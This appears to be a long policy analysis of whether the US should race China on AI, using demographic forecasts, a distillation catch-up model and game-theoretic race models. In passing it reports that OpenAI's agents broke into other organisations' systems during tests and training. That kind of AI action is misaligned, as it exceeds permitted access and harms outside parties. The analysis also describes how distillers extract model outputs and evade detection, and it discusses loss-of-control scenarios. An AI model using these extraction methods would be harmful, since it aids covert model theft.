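Forecasters usually predict a country's power from its population by reasoning that fewer workers produce less, and that a smaller economy supports a smaller army and less research. AI that does people's work would weaken the link between the number of workers and output.

Suppose a country has *L* human workers and AI that does the work of *M* more, and suppose for simplicity that the two are interchangeable. If the number of people falls by 1%, the total amount of labour falls by

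*L* / (*L* + *M*) percent.

Adding 1% more workers raises the total amount of work done by 1% without AI, by 0.5% if AI does as much work as people do, and by 0.1% if AI does nine times as much. In the last case, a forecaster who knows the size of the workforce can infer very little about the size of the economy.

AI could make up for China's loss of workers quickly. In the 15-year example, China loses 141 million people of working age. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because there were more chips and they were better at this kind of work. If China had AI that did the work of one million people, and its capacity grew at that rate, it would replace the missing 141 million in a little over three years. Export controls would probably slow this growth, and China's AI would have to be good enough to do those workers' jobs.

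People and AI aren't fully interchangeable, though. If AI can write reports but can't lift an elderly patient, a country with many elderly patients will still need human care workers, and a shortage of them could hold back the rest of the economy. Ageing would then still hurt China, though less than older forecasts imply.

Even so, China's ageing is a weak answer to the race argument if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is the case that worries people most. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. If that happens, the number of 40-year-olds in China will be of little use for estimating its power in 2040.

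### Which decisions the forecasts inform

Structural forecasts are most useful for decisions that take as long to have an effect as the forecast changes take to happen, because the changes come in time to matter and their direction is fairly clear. Japan and South Korea, for example, will lose a large share of their workers by the 2060s, so Washington can't assume that these allies will provide as many soldiers and factories as they do now. India's population passed China's in 2023 and is much younger, which makes a close relationship with India more valuable over the next 30 years. The same forecasts are relevant to immigration, where to build chip factories, and whether to buy warships that will serve until the 2060s.

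They also count against one version of the race argument, in which China will dominate by size unless America wins now. If China's workforce shrinks and its growth falls towards America's, size alone won't give it dominance, and America could lose the lead in AI for a year or two and later regain it. This is the best argument for patience, but it assumes that America could recover a lost lead. Someone who accepts the first premise in Bessent's form rejects that assumption. Population figures can't settle the disagreement, because it is about how fast AI improves itself.

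The forecasts are almost no help in deciding whether a laboratory should spend three more months testing a model in 2027, whether Congress should require such tests, or whether the industry should slow down for a year. The size of China's workforce will barely change during that year. Forecasts of chip deliveries, the performance of Huawei's next processors, and the time Chinese laboratories need to match a new American model are more useful, and analysts can check them within months.

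## Whether going faster widens the lead

The third premise of the race argument is that faster development keeps or widens the American lead. Going faster probably does widen the lead, but by much less than it would if the two countries worked in isolation, because Chinese developers learn from American models and American progress gives them more to learn from. Making it harder to copy American work could widen the lead more.

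### What a follower gains from the leader

Chinese AI developers benefit in several ways from being behind. In a December 2026 analysis of what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI, ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who can keep up with far less effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind.

Distillation lets a follower train directly on a leading model's successful answers, without repeating the expensive search that produced them. American companies have used most of the text on the internet, so they now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms use more than half of their compute for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

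Followers also learn which ideas work. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Methods also spread through gossip and researchers who change jobs. Even learning that something is possible helps followers, because they then put serious effort into it.

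Data also gets cheaper with time. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest training tasks, and the suppliers often sell the same tasks more widely a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else. Finally, spies can steal research secrets or a finished model.

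All of these gains depend on being behind. A follower has more to copy when the leader is further ahead, and nothing left to copy once it catches up. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it. The Soviet Union had this problem with computer chips. AI Under Heaven, drawing on Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, says that an official ordered Soviet engineers to copy an American chip exactly, and that this policy kept the country in second place.

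American companies also use Chinese models to build their own. Thinking Machines reportedly used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to produce early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But the leader usually has less to gain from this, because the follower's models have fewer abilities that the leader's models lack.

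### How much drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of a 13-month American lead. According to Heffernan, the 13 months come from the past relation between compute and ability, measured on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The institute based the share that distillation recovers on the few published experiments, including DeepSeek's. 80,000 Hours says distillation on this scale is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, since by the same method a compute ratio of 4 to 1 would give half the lead of 16 to 1.

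Both steps are doubtful. With Parrack's lower compute ratio, the institute's method gives roughly America's actual lead, which would leave nothing for distillation to explain.

The experiments were also done under conditions far from those at the frontier. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a much stronger one when the developer has full access to the stronger model's reasoning. A large Chinese model that is a few months behind an American one has less to learn from it, and its developer usually sees less of the reasoning.

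Other analysts have reached similar figures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because the institute counted only distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation matters much less than this. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write the data, but this would be slower and much more expensive. On this account, distillation mainly saves money. But a company short of chips would have less money and compute left for reinforcement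 learning if it had to replace distilled data, so a cut-off would still slow it down somewhat.

The number of messages a company has collected is a poor guide to how much it gained from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers use much of this output for routine work, such as cleaning up data they already have, and finds that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed had very mixed effects. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that start-ups need distillation most, because large technology companies can train on data from their other businesses.

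The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether a particular model's gains came from copying. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable without being caught. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture and denies that the gains came from distillation. Both could be partly right, since a company can copy a rival and also improve its own design. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for the value of drafting, but the evidence would also fit two months or nine.

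### Whether American companies can stop the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses because they look like distillation, so distillers pay even for failed attempts. It says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and they may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says the success rate of testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%.

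Even a 99% cut might leave a useful amount of data. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. At 1% of that rate, or about 360,000 a month, they could still collect 800,000 messages, the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, in a little over two months. Copying a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one, and messages without the reasoning are less useful. But Anthropic can only count the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

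Much of the copying now goes through other people's accounts. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some also sell records of their customers' questions and Claude's answers, which a Chinese developer can buy without ever contacting Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American security agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night. They also suggest quietly sending suspects to a weaker model, which could hurt legitimate customers who run software around the clock.

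Developers can also reconstruct hidden reasoning. Researchers have trained models to work out plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on that reasoning. In programming, much of what matters is visible anyway, because the customer's own computer has to carry out the model's commands. A Chinese developer can record those commands, test the finished code, and train on the successes. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a MiniMax campaign aimed mainly at this kind of programming, which is also the skill a model most needs to help build its successor or to attack other people's software.

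RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Fedasiuk thinks a legal ban on distillation could not be enforced, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

If defences against distillation succeeded, every other Chinese company would have to stop distilling rivals' models, a practice ByteDance already bans. Chinese AI would progress more slowly at first but might later depend less on American work, which would be unwelcome for America.

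The next year should provide better evidence. If distillation is worth six months and the new defences work, Chinese models should fall several months further behind during 2027. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has already missed its expected November release, though Lin's sources mostly blame the new limits on rented chips. Kyle Chan told Lin that losing distillation would first slow the smaller updates between major models, while losing rented chips would delay the major models. If he is right, analysts may be able to tell the two effects apart.

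### A simple model of catching up

The following model is only an illustration. Measure progress in years of American research at its present pace, so that the American speed, *a*, is 1. Let *b* be the speed Chinese developers would manage without any help, and suppose that drafting also closes a fraction *k* of the gap each year. If the gap is *G*, it changes at a yearly rate of

*a* − *b* − *kG*.

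It stops changing when

*G* = (*a* − *b*) / *k*.

If *b* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.86, the gap settles at 0.58 years, or seven months. This matches the measured lead only because of the value of *k*, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Once the gap has settled, Chinese models improve as fast as American ones, and half of the Chinese models' progress comes from drafting.

The table shows where the gap settles at other American speeds if *b* and *k* stay the same. Dividing the gap by *a* gives the lead in calendar time, because a slower leader takes longer to make the same amount of progress.

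| American speed | Gap, in months of progress at today's pace | Lead, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 21 | 10.5 |

Going faster widens the lead in this model, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the American speed adds only three and a half months, and no speed could raise the lead above 14 months. Halving *k* by blocking half of the drafting would give a 14-month lead at today's speed. Supporters of going faster can fairly point to the middle column, which shows that American models would be three times as far ahead in ability at double speed. In a military contest, that may matter more than the lead in months.

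Slowing down reduces the American lead less than it would if Chinese progress were independent. If China's rate were fixed, as in the formula near the start, Americans working at three-quarters speed would lose a seven-month lead in 28 months. With drafting, they would still be about five months ahead after a year, and the gap would level off at 3.5 months. If they then returned to full speed, they would gradually regain most of the lead they had lost. At less than half speed, they would eventually be overtaken by China. If they stopped completely, this would happen in about ten months.

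Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". This seems to assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese projects advance partly by following American ones, a slowdown would slow them too, and American companies could slow down by more than their lead before falling behind.

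How much America's speed affects the lead depends on *b*, which can't be determined from the measured lead alone. If *b* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.34, the lead is also seven months, but most Chinese progress is independent. In that case, America would lose its lead after nearly five years at three-quarters speed. The model also assumes that Beijing wouldn't respond to an American sprint by spending more. If it did, *b* would rise and the lead would widen less.

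### Slower research and later releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing AI. In the first, the government or the companies restrict what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to substantially reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

The Institute for Progress's figures show why a cut in compute might shorten the lead so little. If the leading American laboratories halved the compute they use to develop models, their compute advantage would fall from 16-to-1 to 8-to-1. By the institute's method, the lead due to compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation still erased half of that lead, 4.9 months would remain instead of 6.5, a loss of only 1.6 months.

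That calculation covers a single cut, after which compute in both countries grows at the same rate. If American compute grew more slowly than China's every year, the ratio would keep falling until China caught up. A permanent limit therefore needs to rise as China's compute grows.

In the second case, companies keep building models at the same rate but test them for longer before release. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The Chinese model arrives seven months after the American model's release and nine months after its completion. Now suppose the American company waits until September to release its model.

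| How much the Chinese company depends on the release | When it matches the model | Behind the private model | Behind the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | October | 9 months | 1 month |
| Half | January | 12 months | 4 months |
| Completely | April | 15 months | 7 months |

In the middle case, the public gap shrinks from seven months to four while the real gap grows from nine to twelve. Newspapers would report that China was catching up when it was falling further behind. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that delays would probably preserve the real lead and might widen it. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all those customers would go to Chinese competitors.

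Releasing models later slows access to AI rather than its development, so it isn't pacing. It gives companies time to find dangerous flaws before the public can use a model. It does less to prevent accidents inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into other organisations' systems during tests and training, before release. A delay also doesn't stop a spy from stealing the unreleased model.

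### Spending part of the compute advantage on safety

In October 2026 Parrack argued in a paper for Forethought, a research organisation, that America can accept a slower pace of AI development because its lead of several years in compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Research speed rises less than compute because extra experiments and AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

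If research speed follows a simple power of compute, Parrack's two figures imply that it rises with roughly the square root of compute. An American laboratory could then match its Chinese rival's research speed using 29% of its own compute. If it used 57%, which is twice the rival's compute, it would be 1.4 times as fast as the rival and could use the other 43% for safety and security. Parrack suggests that America's lead would still grow with twice China's research compute.

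That conclusion doesn't hold if drafting is important. If America spent 43% of its compute on safety, its speed would fall from 1.9 times China's to 1.4 times, or three-quarters of its present pace. In the model above, America would still be ahead, but its lead would eventually shrink from seven months to 3.5. If America slowed to China's unaided speed, drafting would close the gap almost completely.

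Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow companies much, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, pauses after accidents and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A company that works 10% faster but loses six weeks of the year to such setbacks makes 97% of the progress it would have made at its original speed without them. This is a stronger argument for avoiding haste than for working at three-quarters speed. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and that protection would reduce *k*.

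The argument assumes that the compute ratio is right and will last, that research speed keeps rising with compute in the same way, and that the leading American companies all slow down together. If only one slowed down, its American rivals would take its place and China would benefit from following them instead.

### Three ways the advantage could shrink

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. The AI Futures Project assumed this in its 2025 scenario, which gave a Chinese national project 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American company 15% to 20%. With those shares, Parrack's estimate implies that the American company would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese project. It would need half to two-thirds of its compute to match that project, leaving far less to spare for safety.

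Another objection is that export controls might fail while America is slowing down. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute at the time. More recently, the Institute for Progress estimated that smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and rented ones nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

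These chips help China whether or not American research continues, so they raise *b* and a slowdown wouldn't take them away. A slowdown might give China more of them, because American customers currently buy the chips that China can't, and they would need fewer if they trained less. If the ratio between leading laboratories halved to 1.75, the American speed advantage would drop from 1.9 to about 1.3.

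Better Chinese methods would have the same effect as more chips. AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more compute can test more ideas and that Chinese innovations soon help American companies too. This reply is convincing as long as Chinese companies keep publishing. If one of them made a large discovery and kept it secret, it would help China alone, and nobody outside would know that *b* had risen.

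The last objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Analysts know the size of the lead only to within a few months, so a slowdown meant to use up half of it could use up all of it. American companies could then build on the work of Chinese ones, more easily than Chinese companies do the reverse now, because most of the best Chinese models are free to download. But a Chinese company in the lead would have less reason to give its models away, and Beijing might stop it from doing so.

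### If AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement gives the best argument for going faster, because it could let a lead feed on itself. Suppose that each year of lead adds *m* to the leader's speed, because its researchers have better AI to help them. The gap then settles at

(*a* − *b*) / (*k* − *m*).

If *m* is half of *k*, the lead is twice as long. If *m* is at least *k*, the lead keeps growing. With *k* at 0.86, the lead would keep growing if being seven months ahead added half of today's American speed. If developers had blocked half of the drafting, adding a quarter would be enough.

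METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes this more plausible than it sounds. But Chinese researchers also have AI help, and *m* depends on how much more the newest models help than models seven months older. If the older models help nearly as much, the extra speed from being ahead is small.

Under these conditions, the first country to automate its research could gain far more than a few months. ChinaTalk considers limits on research, including on using AI to build AI, which would slow the process that might make a lead permanent. If American companies accepted these limits and a Chinese company didn't, the Chinese company could start automating its research first, even with worse models and fewer chips. Drafting would help it get that far, since distilled abilities also improve a company's starting position for building later models, as Wildeford points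 out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

Compute would probably limit how much a Chinese company gains from a head start. The AI Futures Project estimated that even 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Suppose a Chinese company starts three months early but improves at a steady rate, and an American company with more chips improves 1.9 times as fast. The American company catches up a little over three months after it starts. If the Chinese company's rate keeps rising as its AI gets better, catching up takes longer and may become impossible.

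The leading company might also stop releasing its best models and use them only for its own research. That would cut off most distillation and give a sprint its best chance of producing a lasting lead. But the company would have to keep its research secret while AI systems did most of it, and it would still lose its gains if somebody stole the model.

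## How each side's racing changes the other's conduct

China's government watches what America does when it decides how fast to develop AI, but Bessent treats China's speed as fixed when he says that China won't pause. If China responds to faster American development by spending more and running fewer safety tests, America gains less from speeding up and both countries' models become more dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to work out when that would happen.

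### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
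3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it is 0, they don't care who wins. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

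The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by ∆. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − ∆, so winning is worth about *s* − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will cut corners only if winning is worth more, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to

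∆ / *e*,

or with complete safety if ∆ is larger than *e*.

If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, the gap between them, ∆, is 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

With µ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

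| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility and extra competitors make disaster more likely in every column. Knowledge of capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. A higher µ, which means that skill matters more than risk-taking, makes every race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, a higher µ can also make extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

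These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ for real AI, and real developers, unlike the teams in the model, don't know exactly how dangerous their choices are.

Supporters of racing can point out that, in the model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions without falling behind. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that America could use part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. But luck decides who is ahead in the model, so it shows that a lead is valuable, but not that cutting precautions to get one is. America also has several frontier developers. If they compete as fiercely with one another as with China, the rows for five teams describe the race better, and shutting China out of the race would remove little of the danger.

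The paper leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not bear to fall behind. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China won implies an enmity close to 1.

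### When a close race is safer

In the model above, a narrower gap between two teams that know each other's capabilities never makes the leader more careful. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a close race can be safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. States have a reason to wait because one that learns enough can deploy without risk.

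A state with poor technology has little chance of winning by deploying it early, so it waits. A state that is behind but capable may deploy early anyway, because it will probably lose if it waits. If it catches up, it takes less risk, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when the states are very hostile and the trailing state's technology is good enough to win. When they are less hostile, the trailing state waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous.

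China's models are good but several months behind. Whether this position makes China reckless depends on how bad its leaders think losing would be, and American officials who talk about global dominance give them reason to think it would be very bad.

The same paper finds that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can hold those versions back until they have learned to use them safely. A modest improvement in safety can therefore lead them to deploy versions they had been holding back. Larger improvements help, and small ones are more likely to help when the rivals are very hostile, because such rivals would have taken the risk anyway.

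Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a slightly better technology makes victory much more likely. In such races, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Aschenbrenner describes a race of this kind, in which a few months could be decisive, so the people who believe most strongly in the first premise are recommending the riskiest race.

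The lawyers and philosophers who want a truce see a close race as a reason for one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that America should have responded to DeepSeek's success by racing less. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth -3 and calling off the race is worth 0. Racing then makes sense only for a country with more than a 75% chance of winning, so two evenly matched countries should both want a truce.

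But a country with an 80% chance of winning the race should refuse such a bargain. America, with a lead of about seven months and far more chips, might think its chances are that good. Goldstein and Salib accept that a race can have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last, which gives the leader more reason to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. They find that when being first is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

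### Two games

Whether both countries could hold back depends on which of two games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to race no matter what the other does. In the made-up figures below, America's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

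If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They give each side these payoffs:

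| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the two countries may both hold back or both race, depending on how much they trust each other. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to America and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so America should hold back if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better however much America trusts China.

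The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether a country would rather race or hold back when its rival holds back. Suppose racing alone would bring America a dominance worth 10 points more than mutual restraint, but losing control of the AI would leave it 100 points worse off than mutual restraint. Racing alone is then better if the chance of losing control is below one in 11, or about 9%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that sees a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who thinks it is higher sees a stag hunt, even if they agree about everything China would do.

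Katzke and Futerman think a race would be dangerous enough to make the competition a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if the other does too. They think a race could lead to war, a loss of control over AI, or a few people seizing power in the winning country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a formal model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

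A state can rationally take an enormous risk if it expects its rival to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either Chinese domination or a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman count these two outcomes as equally bad for America, so America goes ahead because building carries the lower risk.

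From a wider human standpoint, Chinese domination is less bad than extinction, because people would survive it. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The 20% in the example also depends on what America does. An American project would probably raise it, while American restraint that China could verify might bring it below 10%.

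Two countries can race in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so seeing America and China race would not show which game they are playing. The best evidence is what a government does when it is confident that its rival is holding back. One worrying case is the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, three years after President Nixon ended America's programme, but secretly expanded its own. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma, although some Soviet officials seem to have believed that America was cheating too, in which case the Soviet expansion would also fit a stag hunt.

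American officials give reasons for racing that fit different models in game theory. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" is a reason to race in a stag hunt, and implies that America could pause if China did. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a reason to race whatever China does. Only a government that held the first view would have a reason to find out whether China might hold back.

Rendall and colleagues do not see in China the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or clear public signs that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. But a shortage of chips could also explain this. China would give better evidence of restraint if it obtained many more chips and still used them mainly to spread AI through its economy. Even then, the two countries might have different preferences. If America would race whatever happened, China would race too, even if it preferred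 mutual restraint.

### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up racing. In a security dilemma, each side's defensive measures make the other feel less safe, so it responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner fix them or help an army exploit them. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending.

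In her 2024 essay, Werner described how the two sides' racing could form a loop. The more Americans say that the winner in AI takes everything, the more reason China has to speed up, and the more China speeds up, the more justified Americans feel.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, may have come close to starting such a loop in 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. If Congress had followed the advice, China might have started the project the commission feared.

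So far, the loop has been weaker than Werner feared. American officials have talked about a race since 2017, yet China's published plans still concentrate on using AI. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Beijing responded strongly when Washington cut off its supply of chips. This suggests that Beijing reacts more to losing something it needs than to American companies speeding up, though it might react differently if it thought they were about to gain a permanent advantage.

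The catch-up model in the previous section shows how much China's reaction would matter if America, starting with a seven-month lead, went 25% faster.

| How China's own research responds | American lead, in calendar months |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.4 |
| Speeds up by 25% too | 7.0 |
| Adds as much speed as America does | 5.6 |

In the second case, both countries are developing AI faster and America has gained no time. In the third, it has lost some. If America alone slowed down by a quarter instead, its lead would shrink from seven months to 4.7, but it would stay at seven if both countries did.

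### The same argument in Beijing

A useful test of the race argument is to swap the two countries' names and see whether a Chinese official would find it convincing.

If a lead in AI brings lasting dominance, China has good reason to fear an American lead. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think statements like these give China and Russia clear reason to worry. The second premise, that the rival is close and determined, is easier for China to defend than for the United States, because the United States is already ahead and its government says it wants global dominance in AI.

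The third premise is weaker for China because extra money buys Chinese developers fewer advanced chips than it buys American ones, though they can gain more from copying. The fourth seems about equally strong for both countries, since a Chinese official can also decide that foreign domination is a greater danger than a loss of control. The fifth is stronger for China, which has fewer alternatives to speed. It can restrict mineral exports, but it can't stop America from buying advanced chips. Apart from the third premise, the argument for speed is at least as good for China as for America.

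This doesn't refute the American argument, since an American can consistently think that his own country would use a decisive strategic advantage better than China would. Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims: AI could give a superpower such an advantage, America could build that AI soon enough, American dominance would be good, and racing is still America's best choice after other countries react.

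Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone controlling a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans. The usual reason for trusting American leaders is that elections, courts and a divided government restrain them, but those restraints become less reliable as the technology becomes more decisive.

Mateusz's fourth claim does worst on the test. An American who finds the race argument convincing should expect Chinese officials to find their version convincing too. So he has to subtract the effects of a Chinese response from what he hopes to gain by going faster.

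### Attacking first

A state that thinks it is losing the race and expects the winner to dominate it may try to stop the race by force. Katzke and Futerman argue that America could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if China didn't understand the stakes, America kept the project secret, or China thought it could win.

They don't think any of these would help. If China didn't understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and America would have nobody to beat. The data centres would be too large to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close for America to spare any time for safety.

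China might limit an attack to cyberattacks, or to conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, in the hope that America would not respond with nuclear weapons. Suppose Beijing puts the loss from American dominance at 100 and thinks that dominance is 50% likely. An attack with a 40% chance of preventing it is then worth 20. If Beijing expects to lose 15 from the resulting war, it has a reason to attack. If it thinks American dominance is only 20% likely, the attack is worth 8 and it does not. American success in the race could therefore lead to war, even though the lead was meant to prevent one.

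Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they may doubt that they could destroy a rival's AI programme. An attack would also risk nuclear war over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state would have more reason to take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Another danger is that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis, each thinking it was stronger.

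Katzke and Futerman's argument also has a gap. Chinese leaders might take AI seriously enough to spend heavily on it but not seriously enough to start a war. America would then have a real competitor and little reason to fear an attack. As they acknowledge, their argument also concerns only a race for a decisive military advantage. It is much weaker against the case for staying a year or two ahead in AI generally.

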